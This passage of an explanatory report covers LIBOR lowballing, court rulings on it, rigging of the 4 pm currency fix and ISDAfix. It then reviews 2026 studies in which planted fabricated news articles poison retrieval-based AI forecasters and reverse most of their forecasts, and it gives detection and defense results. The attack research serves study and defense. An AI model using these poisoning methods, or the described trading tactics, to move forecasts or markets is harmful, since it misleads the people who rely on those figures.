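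Most of the time this changed the published rate less than one might expect. Barclays still submitted higher figures than most of its rivals, and its three-month dollar figure was among the top four, or tied with them, on 89 percent of days between September 2007 and December 2008. A figure that starts in the top four and stays there never enters the average. But on March 17, 2008, after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, managers told the submitters to match the rest of the market. Barclays cut its one-month figure by 23 basis points, its six-month figure by 33 and its twelve-month figure by 46. For each of these terms, between five and eight banks now submitted higher figures than Barclays, so all three of its figures fell within the middle eight used to calculate the average.

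The greater damage came from many banks understating their rates at once. If all 16 banks understate by 20 basis points, the trimmed mean is 20 basis points too low, because trimming only removes figures that differ from the others. Barclays' submitters believed the other panel banks were understating by more than Barclays was. An AI feed that averages many runs of one model would have a similar problem if every run retrieved the same fabricated article, because the distorted forecasts would agree with one another.

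Lowballing always pushed submissions down, but outsiders could not tell whether a derivatives desk wanted a high or a low rate on a given day without knowing its positions. At Barclays the two motives sometimes conflicted. In September 2007, when the press was already asking about Barclays' high figures, its dollar traders were pressing for high submissions, and the submitter put their interest at "a couple of million dollars a basis point".

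Central banks also cared how high the figures looked. On October 29, 2008, a senior Barclays executive and the Bank of England discussed how outsiders saw Barclays' submissions. The regulator concluded that the Bank of England had not given an instruction to lower them, but that the message was misunderstood as it passed down through Barclays, and submitters came to believe they were under orders. A BBC Radio 4 program, *The Lowball Tapes*, later alleged that the Bank of England had instructed banks to push LIBOR down, and by much more than the traders ever did.

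### How large was the distortion?

Measuring the distortion requires an estimate of what LIBOR would have been with honest submissions, and during the crisis there were few loans on which to base one. Some of the most direct estimates came from the Barclays submitters. In late November 2007 one of them put the true cost of money 5 to 15 basis points above the rates that banks were submitting. According to another email in early December, Barclays submitted a one-month rate of 5.30 percent while paying 5.40. The submitters were in the market every morning, but they saw only the rates that lenders offered Barclays, and other banks may have borrowed at lower rates.

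Outsiders compared LIBOR with prices from other markets. In May 2008 the Wall Street Journal calculated borrowing costs from the price of insurance against each bank's default. By that measure, the panel's reported rates were too low by about a quarter of a percentage point on average. The method's weakness is that the price of default insurance also reflects how easily it trades and how nervous its sellers are, and both changed sharply in 2008.

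The economists Connan Snider and Thomas Youle also concluded in 2010 that some banks had understated their borrowing costs, but they explained this differently. They found that submissions clustered around the fourth-lowest figure on the panel, the edge of the group that the calculation discards. A bank trying to lower the fixing gains nothing by going below that edge, just as 5.20 achieved no more than 5.12 in the worked example. A bank trying only to look sound has no particular reason to stop there. They therefore suspected that the banks were protecting their trading books. Citigroup, for instance, reported in early 2009 that it would gain $936 million in net interest revenue if rates fell by 0.25 percentage points each quarter. That figure covers interest rates in general, not LIBOR alone, so it is evidence of an incentive rather than of manipulation.

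Official bodies that looked at similar data saw no problem. In March 2008 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, said the available data did not support the claim that banks had manipulated their submissions to profit from their positions. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund judged dollar LIBOR an accurate measure of what a typical creditworthy bank paid. A few weeks earlier, a Barclays submitter had proposed 4.75 percent for one-month dollars because he had just borrowed at that rate, but then agreed to report 4.50 percent. That was still 50 basis points above the next highest submission on the panel.

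Estimates of the damage to users also vary widely. An official in the inspector general's office of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, calculated that the two may have lost more than $3 billion. When LIBOR was too low, people and institutions receiving interest linked to it lost money, while those paying it gained. A homeowner with a LIBOR mortgage therefore probably benefited when banks understated the rate.

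Individual favors for traders mostly moved LIBOR by a fraction of a basis point on a single day. Lowballing may have lowered it by tens of basis points for months, although that figure depends on which market one uses to estimate the honest rate.

### What made it possible

**There were few loans behind the estimates.** Each bank estimated the rate it would pay to borrow, but for most currencies and maturities it had not borrowed that morning. Submitters had to rely on other markets, brokers' opinions and judgment, and without transactions nobody could show that a submission was wrong. After mid-2007, lending in London for longer than overnight almost stopped. In November 2008 Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament that nobody was really borrowing at LIBOR any more.

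**The banks did not separate submitters from the traders with money at stake.** RBS management seated derivatives traders beside submitters and encouraged them to talk. At Barclays, traders discussed their requests openly, and one would shout across the desk to check that no colleague wanted the rate to go the other way. In September 2007 a senior Barclays manager warned that submitters should not know the traders' positions. The compliance department considered an information barrier but decided the bank did not need one. Two weeks after the manager's warning, a trader told a submitter that his desk was "rooting for a high LIBOR tomorrow". By then the submitter knew he was not supposed to hear this, but he replied with a guess at how much higher the figure should be. The regulator's first record of a submitter refusing a trader's request is from May 2009.

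**LIBOR's administrator belonged to the industry that it supervised.** When doubts about LIBOR reached the press in 2008, the administrator, the British Bankers' Association, asked the panel banks for comments. The manager who wrote Barclays' reply had been telling its submitters to lower their figures, but he did not mention this. In August the association announced that all the contributing banks were confident in their submissions, and it kept the existing process. A few weeks later the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and Barclays' managers again told submitters to lower their figures.

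**Nobody kept records that would let an auditor check a submission.** Barclays had no controls specific to LIBOR until December 2009, and the policy it introduced then did not require submitters to record how they had reached a figure. The bank did not begin spot checks comparing submissions with its actual borrowing until May 2010. Three managers with some responsibility for the submitters' desk each gave investigators a different answer about who was in charge of its controls, and none accepted that it was his own job. The case against the banks rests on traders' emails and recorded calls, which were made for other purposes.

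The association published every bank's figure each day, which seems sensible for a benchmark. Outsiders used the figures to spot suspicious submissions, but publication also gave banks a reason to understate their rates, because a high figure carried a stigma. In 2008 the association considered ways to remove that stigma while keeping the process open, but it found no real support for any of them and left the rule unchanged.

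### What the courts decided

Prosecutors in both countries charged individual traders and submitters with fraud, but courts have since overturned most of the resulting convictions. In the United States, a jury convicted Connolly and a colleague, Gavin Black, in 2018. The prosecution argued that a bank had one true rate each day, the lowest at which it could borrow, and that any other figure was a lie. In January 2022 the federal appeals court in New York reversed both convictions. It held that if the bank could have borrowed at the submitted rate, the submission was not false, whatever the reason for choosing it. The government had not shown that Deutsche Bank was unable to borrow at the rates the traders had influenced. By 2022 US courts had overturned or vacated every conviction of a trader in the affair.

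In Britain, the Serious Fraud Office prosecuted 20 people over LIBOR and Euribor between 2013 and 2019. Juries convicted seven, two pleaded guilty, and eleven were acquitted, including all six brokers accused of conspiring with Tom Hayes. Hayes, who had traded yen derivatives in Tokyo for UBS and then Citigroup, was sentenced to 14 years in prison, reduced to 11 on appeal. Carlo Palombo, a Barclays trader, was sentenced to four years over Euribor.

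Hayes never denied asking submitters for rates that suited his positions. His defense was that on a typical morning a bank might be able to borrow at a range of rates, say 1.21 to 1.25 percent, that any rate in that range was a legitimate submission, and that he had asked only for the one that helped him. His trial judge told the jury that a submission could not, as a matter of law, be genuine or honest if the submitter had considered commercial interests at all. Because Hayes had admitted making the requests, this instruction prevented the jury from considering his defense.

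On July 23, 2025, the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Hayes and Palombo. It reasoned that LIBOR asked for an opinion, and that an opinion is false only if the person giving it does not hold it. Whether a submitter held it was a question of fact for the jury to decide, not the judge. A jury might well infer from a trader's request that the submitted figure was not the submitter's real view, but no rule of law obliged it to. The court nevertheless said that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted either man.

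The English and American tests apply differently to Connolly's request. Under the American test, 4.295 percent was false only if Deutsche Bank could not have borrowed at that rate. The Supreme Court pointed out that a bank can always borrow at more than the market rate, so nobody could prove under that test that a submission was falsely high. Under the English test, 4.295 was false if the submitter did not believe it, and his earlier estimate of 4.29 would be evidence that he did not.

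The same difficulty would arise with an AI feed. An operator that published 0.72 when its system had produced 0.70 could say that both numbers lay within the normal range for repeated runs of the model. Investigators could test that claim only if the operator had stored the runs. In 2012, after the conduct in these cases, the British Parliament created a specific offense of making false or misleading statements in the setting of certain benchmarks. Prosecutors must still prove that the person knew the statement was false or misleading, or was reckless about it.

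On October 7, 2026, the Court of Appeal also quashed the convictions of Jay Merchant, Jonathan Mathew, Alex Pabon, Philippe Moryoussef and Colin Bermingham, all formerly of Barclays, whose sentences had ranged from two to eight years. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, had found nothing to distinguish their cases from those of Hayes and Palombo, according to its *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders’ convictions are quashed* (2026). ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026) reports that the Serious Fraud Office did not oppose the five appeals and has said it will not retry Hayes or Palombo.

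Two days later the court quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty over Euribor and received a five-year sentence. He had argued that he entered the plea on a wrong understanding of the law (Harris-Davison, 2026, *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*). The judges said they would give their reasons later. Of the nine British convictions, only that of Peter Johnson, a former Barclays employee who had also pleaded guilty, remained in place.

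None of these rulings reviewed the regulators' findings against the banks, which rest on different rules. The Financial Services Authority did not have to prove that anyone had lied. Its principles require a firm to observe proper standards of market conduct and to control its risks, and a bank that lets traders lobby its submitters breaks them even if every figure it submits is defensible. The Supreme Court also accepted the regulators' reading of the LIBOR definition, on which their notices depend, that a bank could not take its own commercial advantage into account.

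The fines are limited in a different way, because no court heard the evidence in full. The banks settled early in return for discounts, 30 percent for Barclays and 20 percent for UBS. UBS also agreed to plead guilty to wire fraud in the US, as Out-Law reported, about nine years before the appeals court narrowed what counts as a false submission, so its US settlement looks more open to question. But the messages are not in dispute, nor is the fact that traders asked for rates to suit their positions and submitters agreed.

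## How dealers moved the 4 pm currency fix

Dealers manipulated the most widely used currency benchmark even though it was calculated from real trades. Using real trades is an obvious remedy for the weakness of LIBOR, which relied on banks' estimates of a price at which they seldom traded. The dealers moved the currency benchmark by buying and selling in a market that turned over about $5 trillion a day in 2013. The published rate correctly recorded the prices of real trades, but the dealers had pushed those prices. This was source gaming, and an AI feed that relies on market prices can be distorted in the same way.

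### Orders at a price nobody knew yet

The benchmark was the 4 pm London rate that the WM Company and Reuters published for each currency pair. *Forex Trading and the WMR Fix* (Evans, 2017) reports that in 1993 the company behind the MSCI share indices announced it would use this rate to value foreign shares, and that other index providers followed. *Fixing the Fix*, a study for the UK regulator by Evans, O'Neill and colleagues (2018), cites an estimate that funds with $6 trillion in assets tracked indices that relied on the rate.

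A fund that tracks an index wants to exchange currency at the same rate as the index. Its manager therefore told a bank, by 3:45 pm, to buy or sell a certain amount at the 4 pm rate. Many managers did this on the last trading day of the month, when trading in euros against dollars during the fix ran at about seven times its normal pace.

Until February 2015, WM/Reuters calculated the 4 pm fix for the main currencies from prices between 3:59:30 and 4:00:30. It sampled prices every second from electronic trading platforms and took medians, regardless of trade size. For the pound against the dollar, the prices came from a single platform, run by Reuters. The benchmark therefore depended on one minute of trading in a small part of the currency market.

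A bank that accepts such an order takes on a risk. Suppose it has agreed to buy £100 million from a client at the fix. If it waits until later to sell the pounds, and the rate has fallen by 0.2 cents, it loses $200,000. The normal way to avoid this is to sell pounds shortly before and during the window. The bank's result is then

profit = amount × (average selling price − fix)

The bank's own selling lowers the fix. A trader who sells heavily to push a price down usually loses money by having to buy back after the price has recovered. A dealer with client orders does not need to buy back in the market, because the clients deliver the pounds at the fix, which the dealer's selling has just lowered.

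### An afternoon at RBS

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), called the Financial Services Authority until April 2013, reconstructed one attempt from chat messages and trading records. At 3:22 pm a trader at another bank told an RBS trader and two others in a chat room that his bank had about £200 million to sell at the fix. Over the next half hour, all four disclosed their orders. The first trader's bank also matched part of its selling with buyers outside the chat room. Traders called this "clearing the decks", because it removed buyers whose orders might otherwise have supported the price at 4 pm.

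RBS's own orders changed as the afternoon went on, and for a short time it had £25 million more to buy than to sell. Its client orders eventually required it to sell £202 million. Through deals with other market participants, it raised the amount it would sell to £399 million, a tactic called "building". It sold most of this on the Reuters platform:

| Period | RBS sold | Rate at start | Rate at end |
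|---|---|---|---|
| 3:50:30 to 3:59:30 | £167 million | 1.6276 | 1.6233 |
| 3:59:30 to 4:00:30 (the window) | £182 million | 1.6233 | 1.6213 |

RBS accounted for more than 32 percent of all sales of pounds for dollars on the platform during the window. WM/Reuters published a fix of 1.6218, and RBS made $615,000. If that profit came from the whole £399 million, RBS had sold its pounds at an average of about 1.62334:

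£399 million × (1.62334 − 1.6218) ≈ $615,000

At the same prices, selling only the £202 million that its clients' orders required would have earned about $311,000, so building roughly doubled the profit. The true effect was probably larger, because the extra selling also helped lower the fix.

Clients selling pounds received $1.6218 per pound, down from $1.6276 ten minutes earlier, a difference of about $1.2 million on £202 million. The manipulation did not cause all of it, because the banks' genuine client orders to sell would have pushed the pound down anyway. Clients buying pounds at the fix that day gained.

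The FCA described a similar attempt to move the European Central Bank's 1:15 pm euro rate in its notice to Citi. Citi had to buy €83 million for its clients and built this up to €542 million, partly by taking over orders from two rivals. Other rivals, who had euros to sell, found buyers elsewhere so that their selling would not oppose Citi's buying. One then told the Citi trader that he "shud be nice and clear to mangle". Citi believed the central bank took its rate from the first trade at exactly 1:15 on one platform. In the last 15 seconds, Citi placed four buy orders, each larger and at a higher price than the one before. The last was for €400 million at 1.3222, which became the published rate.

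Citi made $99,000, much less per euro than RBS had made per pound. But it had to hold the price up only for an instant, and it could be fairly sure of the result. When another trader mentioned the published rate in the chat room, Citi's trader replied, "always was gonna be".

### The penalties

On November 12, 2014, the FCA fined five banks a total of £1.1 billion. That day the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2014), which regulates US derivatives markets, ordered the same five to pay more than $1.4 billion in total. In May 2015 four banks agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to fix the price of euros and dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Major Banks Agree to Parent-Level Guilty Pleas*. The Federal Reserve (2015) fined six banks at the same time, and Barclays, which had not joined the November settlements, paid the FCA £284 million and the CFTC $400 million.

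| Bank | FCA (£ million) | CFTC ($ million) | Justice Department ($ million) | Federal Reserve ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | 284 | 400 | 650 | 342 |
| Citi | 226 | 310 | 925 | 342 |
| HSBC | 216 | 275 | none | none |
| JPMorgan | 222 | 310 | 550 | 342 |
| RBS | 217 | 290 | 395 | 274 |
| UBS | 234 | 290 | none for currencies | 342 |
| Bank of America | none | none | none | 205 |

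UBS had breached its earlier settlement over LIBOR, so it agreed to plead guilty to LIBOR fraud and pay another $203 million. Euromoney's *$4.2 billion FX fines are just the beginning* reports that in November 2014 another US bank regulator also fined JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America a total of $950 million, and the Swiss authority penalized UBS 134 million francs. The Justice Department put the total for the five banks that agreed to plead guilty at nearly $9 billion.

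The authorities penalized banks on different grounds. The FCA penalized them for failing to control their traders, and said it was not practicable to calculate how much RBS had gained. The CFTC charged banks with attempted manipulation, which does not require proof that a rate moved. The Federal Reserve cited unsafe practices, and in Bank of America's case found only that traders had discussed the possibility of an agreement.

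The Justice Department's case concerned euro-dollar traders who called their chat room "The Cartel." Between December 2007 and January 2013, they coordinated their trading around both daily fixes and agreed to hold back bids or offers that would have hurt another member's position.

Some of this happened while the banks knew that regulators were investigating LIBOR. After Barclays was fined over LIBOR in June 2012, RBS reviewed its other benchmarks, but it began with those based on submissions and did not review those based on trades until mid-2013. In August 2012 it banned its traders from permanent chat rooms with rivals, though some traders exploited exceptions to the ban. Citi's automated monitoring of chat rooms, which started in July 2011, missed the messages that the FCA later quoted.

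### Hedging or manipulation?

The FCA accepted that a bank honestly hedging to protect itself can move the fix and earn a profit. It also accepted that dealers may sometimes match opposite orders with one another before the fix, a practice they had discussed at a Bank of England group. It objected that traders told rivals about their clients' orders, arranged who would trade with whom to push the rate in one direction, and traded far more than those orders required. RBS, for example, traded £399 million when it needed to trade £202 million, which is hard to explain as hedging.

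Comparing volumes would not catch the dealer modeled in *Principal Trading Arrangements* (Baldauf, Frei and Mollner, 2020), which buys exactly what the client ordered, takes no position of its own and conspires with nobody. The client pays the price at the end of the trading period and cannot see when the dealer buys. Suppose the order is for £200 million, and every £100 million the dealer buys in either half of the period raises the rate in that half by 0.1 cents.

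| Dealer buys | Dealer pays above the starting rate | Client pays above the starting rate | Dealer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million, then £100 million | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| £50 million, then £150 million | $250,000 | $300,000 | $50,000 |

If the dealer delays a quarter of its purchases, it gains $50,000 and the client loses $100,000. Traders call this tactic "banging the close". Baldauf and colleagues recommend paying the dealer a volume-weighted average price instead. In a simplified version of their model, this removes the incentive to delay.

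Their paper also describes such a dispute, in which a client agreed with HSBC to exchange $3.5 billion for pounds at the fix, then accused the bank of manipulating the rate by doing much of its buying inside the window. An honest bank would also buy inside the window, so the timing alone could not show whether HSBC had manipulated the rate. Baldauf and colleagues say such trading persists partly because the law does not clearly separate hedging in advance from front-running, which means exploiting a client's order by trading ahead of it.

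The Justice Department's charge depended less on that distinction, because an agreement among competitors to fix prices is illegal even if each has orders to hedge. The banks pleaded guilty, so no trial tested the evidence against them. A New York jury acquitted three traders from "The Cartel" in October 2018.

### What the price records show

The regulators' cases are individual examples, so they do not establish how often dealers moved the rate. Evans looked for signs of manipulation in the prices of 21 currency pairs from 2004 to 2013. For comparison, he built a model of dealers who compete and know only their own clients' orders. In that model, orders for the fix affect prices only after the fix, when dealers trade with one another to fill them.

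Real prices, by contrast, regularly jumped in the minutes before 4 pm by amounts that were rare at other times. This happened in every pair and every year, especially at the end of the month. On average, prices started drifting toward the eventual fix soon after 3:45, the deadline for client orders. In most pairs, part of the move reversed after the fix. For the euro against the pound, a change of 10 basis points in the five minutes before the fix was typically followed by a reversal of almost 5 basis points in the five minutes after it.

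The reversals were only about one basis point on ordinary days and larger at the end of the month. *The WMR Fix and its Impact on Currency Markets* also calls them small in the data as a whole. It reports that the 4 pm fix is the only time of day when trading is unusually heavy and volatile but a given trade moves the price unusually little. The RBS example fits this pattern, as the pound fell 0.43 cents while RBS sold £167 million before the window but only 0.20 cents while it sold £182 million inside it. Selling before the window may have moved the fix more for each pound sold, although other banks were selling too.

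Evans also tested whether betting on the reversal at the end of each month would have made money. After trading costs, the bet was profitable in most currency pairs, but it lost money in dollars against yen and in pounds against dollars, the pair in the RBS case. Competition among traders normally removes a pattern this visible, and he suggested that collusion might have let it persist.

This evidence for collusion is indirect. Evans had no trading records from the banks, and he acknowledged that a better model of honest competition might produce the same pattern. Honest dealers who hedge early would also push the price before the fix, and it would recover afterwards. Evans also disclosed that he had advised a law firm in a US case about the fix.

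### A longer window

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, recommended a longer window in September 2014. On February 15, 2015, WM/Reuters extended it from one minute to five, running from 3:57:30 to 4:02:30. To shift a median, a manipulator must keep the price away from its normal level for about half the window, which now meant two and a half minutes instead of 30 seconds.

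Evans and colleagues studied the change using Reuters platform order records from 2012 to 2017, which identified 838 trading entities. The reversals were significant in most quarters from 2012 to 2014 and disappeared from 2015. The longer window may not have been the cause, because the reversals shrank steadily in the quarters after Bloomberg reported the rigging in June 2013. The dealers that regulators later fined also cut their trading by a fifth. The researchers did not claim to know which change mattered most.

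They also inserted false trades at extreme prices into simulated data. These trades moved a five-minute fix half as much as a one-minute fix, and moved either by less than one basis point. This is weak reassurance, because RBS pushed down the market price itself rather than adding a few odd prices to the sample. A median gives no protection when nearly every trade in the window takes place at the distorted price.

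The longer window made it harder for funds to match the fix by trading on their own. A fund can buy or sell in small pieces during the window, but its average price will differ somewhat from the published median. This gap, called tracking error, grew by a factor of two to five in the largest currencies. In simulations, the longer window increased it by a factor of only about 2.2. Wider spreads between buying and selling prices explain part of the rest.

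For asset managers trading pounds and Australian dollars, the error was typically one to two basis points, or £10,000 to £20,000 on a £100 million trade. The error should average close to zero, so the longer window mainly adds risk, though wider spreads are a direct cost. A fund can also reduce the error by spreading its order out, and in the simulations, making five trades instead of one cut it by 60 percent.

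Funds that want a guaranteed rate can still leave the order with a bank, which then bears the risk. The Full FX's *FX Fixes* describes work by Johannes Muhle-Karbe and Roel Oomen on how long the fixing window should be for these orders. If it is too short, the bank's hedging moves the rate against clients and they pay too much. If it is too long, hedging becomes too risky for the business to be worthwhile for the bank. In their comparison of three providers' fixes, the length of the window mattered more than the other differences in method.

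Despite the scandal and the extra risk, trading volume at the fix and the mix of participants were broadly the same in 2017 as in 2012.

### ISDAfix

ISDAfix, another benchmark, was a daily rate for interest rate swaps, and dealers used it to settle options on swaps. For the dollar rate, a broker calculated a reference rate each morning from trades and quotes, and a panel of banks then submitted their own rates, which could be the same as the broker's. A bank could therefore try to influence the benchmark by trading just before the broker calculated the reference rate or by submitting a false rate.

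The CFTC (2015) found that Barclays attempted to manipulate ISDAfix and made false reports between January 2007 and June 2012, and fined it $115 million. This brought Barclays's CFTC penalties for benchmark abuses, including those over LIBOR and currencies, to $715 million.

In March 2015 the ICE Swap Rate, which uses market quotes instead of a panel, replaced ISDAfix. *Benchmark regulation and market quality*, a study published by the FCA, found that the swap market became more liquid after the change and attributed this to the greater transparency of a market-based rate.

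## Input poisoning with fabricated news

Someone who wants to move an AI probability feed may need only to publish a false news article. If the system retrieves the article, the model usually forecasts as if the invented event had happened. By contrast, a trader who wanted to move LIBOR needed a cooperative submitter, and a dealer who wanted to move the 4 pm fix needed hundreds of millions of pounds to sell.

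Two research teams tested input poisoning with fabricated news in 2026. Both studied the weakest attacker they could define, a person who knows the forecasting question, wants to raise or lower the forecast probability, and can publish articles. This person cannot see or change the model, its instructions or its searches, and may not know which system will answer the question. The articles mislead the model the way false news misleads a human reader, without any hidden commands.

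Earlier research on poisoning retrieved documents mostly assumed an attacker who had more power, such as access to the search system, and wanted to cause a wrong answer to a factual question. Someone who manipulates a forecast can profit from a partial success, because a linked contract can pay more for every point the forecast moves, even if it stays on the same side of 50 percent.

The main measure in both studies is the reversal rate, which is the share of forecasts initially opposed to the attacker's side that switch to it after an attack. On yes-or-no questions the dividing line is 50 percent, so a move from 48 to 52 percent counts as a reversal, but a move from 10 to 45 percent does not.

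### Forecasters built on small open models

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, used 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench, two thirds of them from Polymarket. Their forecasters searched 17.4 million news articles but could use only those a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date. Each forecaster retrieved 20 documents, rated their relevance from 1 to 6, summarized the best ones and took the median of five forecasts. Two of the three forecasters used the same open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the third used a model from another family. These models are far smaller than those commercial forecasters use.

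In the basic Qwen forecaster, one fabricated article arguing for "yes" reversed 56 percent of the forecasts that had been below 50 percent, and raised probabilities by 0.13 on average. Three articles reversed 70 percent, five reversed 74 percent and ten reversed 89 percent. Ten articles raised probabilities by 0.27, only about twice as much as one. The cost of an attack therefore rises faster than the shift it produces, as in a market, but an attack with one article costs almost nothing.

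Some of these forecasts would have changed anyway. When the researchers ran the basic forecaster twice with no added articles, 12 percent of forecasts changed sides between runs. Adding five neutral articles, balanced between "yes" and "no", moved 30 percent of the eligible forecasts up past 50 percent, because these small models tended to raise their probabilities whenever they read more documents. The share of forecasts reversed was 44 percentage points higher with five slanted articles than with five neutral ones. The researchers did not test one neutral article on its own, so the 56 percent figure includes an unknown share of changes that the slant did not cause.

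The forecasters were also poor to begin with. The basic one had a Brier score of 0.250, no better than always answering 50 percent. Always answering with the share of questions that resolved "yes", 15 percent, would have scored 0.127, and market prices scored 0.074. A better forecaster might have been harder to mislead.

Lu and Zhang also changed the publisher named on the articles. The average shift was 0.215 with major news agencies, 0.212 with obscure websites and 0.214 with the publishers that appeared most often in the collection. A human reader would probably give a news agency's report of a bankruptcy more weight than an unknown website's.

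Stricter filtering for relevance increased the share of fabricated documents. The basic forecaster kept up to ten documents rated at least 4, and about 41% of them were fabricated. A second version kept up to five documents rated at least 5, and about 74% were fabricated. The fabricated articles addressed the question directly and had an average rating of 5.8, compared with 3.4 for genuine news, so the stricter filter removed a larger share of the genuine articles.

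The stricter version was the better forecaster when nobody attacked it, with a Brier score of 0.184. But five slanted articles raised its probabilities by 0.22 more than neutral articles did, compared with 0.18 for the basic version. When the articles opposed the side it had originally favored, its Brier score worsened to 0.372. The two versions also had different instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the filter's effect. However, the stricter version's instructions to rely on base rates and be skeptical of single-source reports should have made it harder to sway.

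One question was whether Tether, the company behind a cryptocurrency designed to hold its value at one dollar, would become insolvent in 2025. The basic forecaster estimated a 15 percent chance, compared with 9 percent in the market. Given five fabricated articles, the forecaster raised its estimate to 95 percent. In its written reasoning in such cases, it treated the invented events as confirmed and as outweighing the base rate.

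### Commercial models

Larger models might be more skeptical. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five commercial ones: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. They used 183 questions about stock returns over the following days and 308 resolved prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. The model saw five news passages, with one fabricated article at the top.

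The article reversed 82 percent of the opposing stock forecasts and 74 percent of the opposing market forecasts. Only 17 percent of opposing stock forecasts reversed when the researchers ran the same system again, and 5 percent of opposing market forecasts reversed when the system did not receive the article. Reversal rates across models ranged from 75 to 97 percent on stocks, where Grok 4.20 reversed most often, and from 73 to 77 percent on the market questions. The larger commercial models were therefore no more resistant than Lu and Zhang's small ones, although the researchers gave the models this article directly, while Lu and Zhang's forecasters had to find theirs.

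To check that the effect did not come simply from adding a document, the researchers put a genuine article in the same position. A genuine article isn't planted to push the decision in a particular direction, so they counted how often the decision changed at all. On stock questions, where the options were "up", "down" and "too small a move to act on", the genuine article changed 22 percent of decisions and the fabricated one changed 64 percent. On market questions the figures were 17 and 52 percent. About a third of the effect therefore comes from adding any new article, and the rest comes from the invented event.

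In one test, a system modeled on xAI's forecaster expected Disney shares to rise 1.4 percent over five days. After it retrieved an invented report that regulators had fined the company $2.5 billion, it forecast a fall of 2.4 percent. A good forecaster would also have lowered its forecast if the fine had been real. The system's mistake was treating the report as true.

### Why a model cannot check a new event

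A language model learns from text that its developer collected up to a certain date. It can reject a claim that contradicts something it learned, but its training data contains no news from after that date, true or false. An article that invents a plausible new event therefore contradicts nothing the model learned.

Zhang and Stadie showed four of the models each news passage separately and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98 percent of the fabricated passages, but also 46 percent of the genuine ones. If a feed's system read 100 passages and one was fabricated, a filter with these error rates would flag about 46 of them, and each flagged passage would have only about a 2 percent chance of being the fabricated one.

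When the researchers told the models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94 percent of the time. But in practice nobody can tell a forecaster how many of its documents are false, and on most days probably none are.

The models also rarely raised doubts. In the written reasoning for forecasts from a single search, they cited the invented event as a reason in 95 percent of forecasts and questioned it in only 6 percent. In the AIA Forecaster, a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater, ten copies of a model, called agents, each run their own searches and make a forecast, and a supervisor model reviews the forecasts. In a rebuilt version, the supervisor noted in 29 percent of attacked runs that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the system replaces the agents' average with the supervisor's forecast only when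 the supervisor is highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. When the agents and the supervisor ran their own searches, the supervisor's forecast replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast toward the fabricated article.

### Whether the search finds the article

The 82 and 74 percent figures apply once the model has read the article. To measure how often a system would find it, Zhang and Stadie added the article to a news archive and let each system search as usual. Let r be the share of runs in which the system retrieves the article, s the reversal rate in those runs, and b the reversal rate when the article is absent. Then

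overall reversal rate = r·s + (1 − r)·b

Four of the five simple forecasters they tested, each of which made a single forecast, retrieved the article in only 2 to 4 percent of runs on stock questions. The fifth, which combined keyword search with a search by meaning, retrieved it in 15 percent. In that forecaster, 76 percent of opposing forecasts reversed when it had retrieved the article and 20 percent when it had not:

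0.15 × 0.76 + 0.85 × 0.20 ≈ 0.28

The attack therefore raised the overall reversal rate from 20 to only about 28 percent.

Leading forecasting systems search much more widely. The researchers rebuilt two of them from published descriptions: the AIA Forecaster, whose technical report Stadie also co-wrote, and xAI's Grok system, which averages eight independent forecasts. The rebuilt versions searched the archive instead of the web. On stock questions, the AIA version retrieved the article in 88 percent of runs and the Grok version in 90 percent.

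Those percentages include a run if any one of the ten agents or eight forecasts retrieved the article. The others may never have seen it, in which case averaging dilutes its effect. The table shows the reversal rates for each subject.

| Subject | Single search, article supplied | Single search, own retrieval | Rebuilt AIA Forecaster, own retrieval | Rebuilt Grok system, own retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
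| Stocks | 80% | 33% | 33% | 41% |
| Sports | 51% | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Politics | 88% | 31% | 63% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 83% | 30% | 46% | 57% |

The stock row covers only the questions that all three systems answered, so its first figure is slightly lower than the 82 percent for the full set. On stocks, the rebuilt AIA system reversed no more often than the simple forecaster, although it found the article five times as often. Most of the simple forecaster's reversals were ordinary variation between runs, whereas the article caused most of the AIA system's. On politics and economic releases, where forecasts rarely change sides on their own, the wider search roughly doubled the article's effect on the Grok system and made the AIA system much easier to move too. Elections and economic releases are also what an AI probability feed would probably cover.

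The choice of model mattered more than the system's design. When the researchers supplied the article to the rebuilt AIA system on stock questions, the article reversed 54 percent of opposing forecasts with three of the commercial models and 96 percent with Grok 4.20.

Sports forecasts were the hardest to move, possibly because published results and standings limit the influence of a single report. Genuine coverage can also keep a forecaster from retrieving a false article. On market questions about whether a price would be above some level on a given date, the simple forecaster retrieved the article in only 5 percent of runs because so many genuine price reports ranked above it. When it did read the article, 88 percent of the opposing forecasts reversed. A feed about an obscure company's default would have less genuine news to protect it than a feed about the next Fed meeting.

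Effects were weaker for more distant events. On a separate set of ForecastBench stock questions, with the article supplied, the simple forecaster reversed 72 percent of opposing forecasts about the next 7 days and 54 percent about the next 30. The AIA system's rate fell from 53 to 38 percent and the Grok system's from 95 to 39 percent. Similarly, Lu and Zhang found that five articles reversed 74 percent of forecasts on Polymarket questions and 58 percent on Metaculus questions, which look further ahead. Metaculus also writes more detailed resolution rules, which may explain part of the gap. Neither study shows what would happen to a feed that forecasts defaults over five years.

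Zhang and Stadie found that the attack barely changed average accuracy, so an operator could not rely on the track record to detect it.

### Defenses and what they cost

The two teams tested six defenses. Each worked against the attack it was built to stop, but none fully withstood an attacker who adapted to it. The table gives reversal rates without and with each defense. Lu and Zhang tested the first three, and Zhang and Stadie tested the last three.

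| Defense | Original attack, without → with | Adapted attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher list | 74% → 14% | 74% → 77% |
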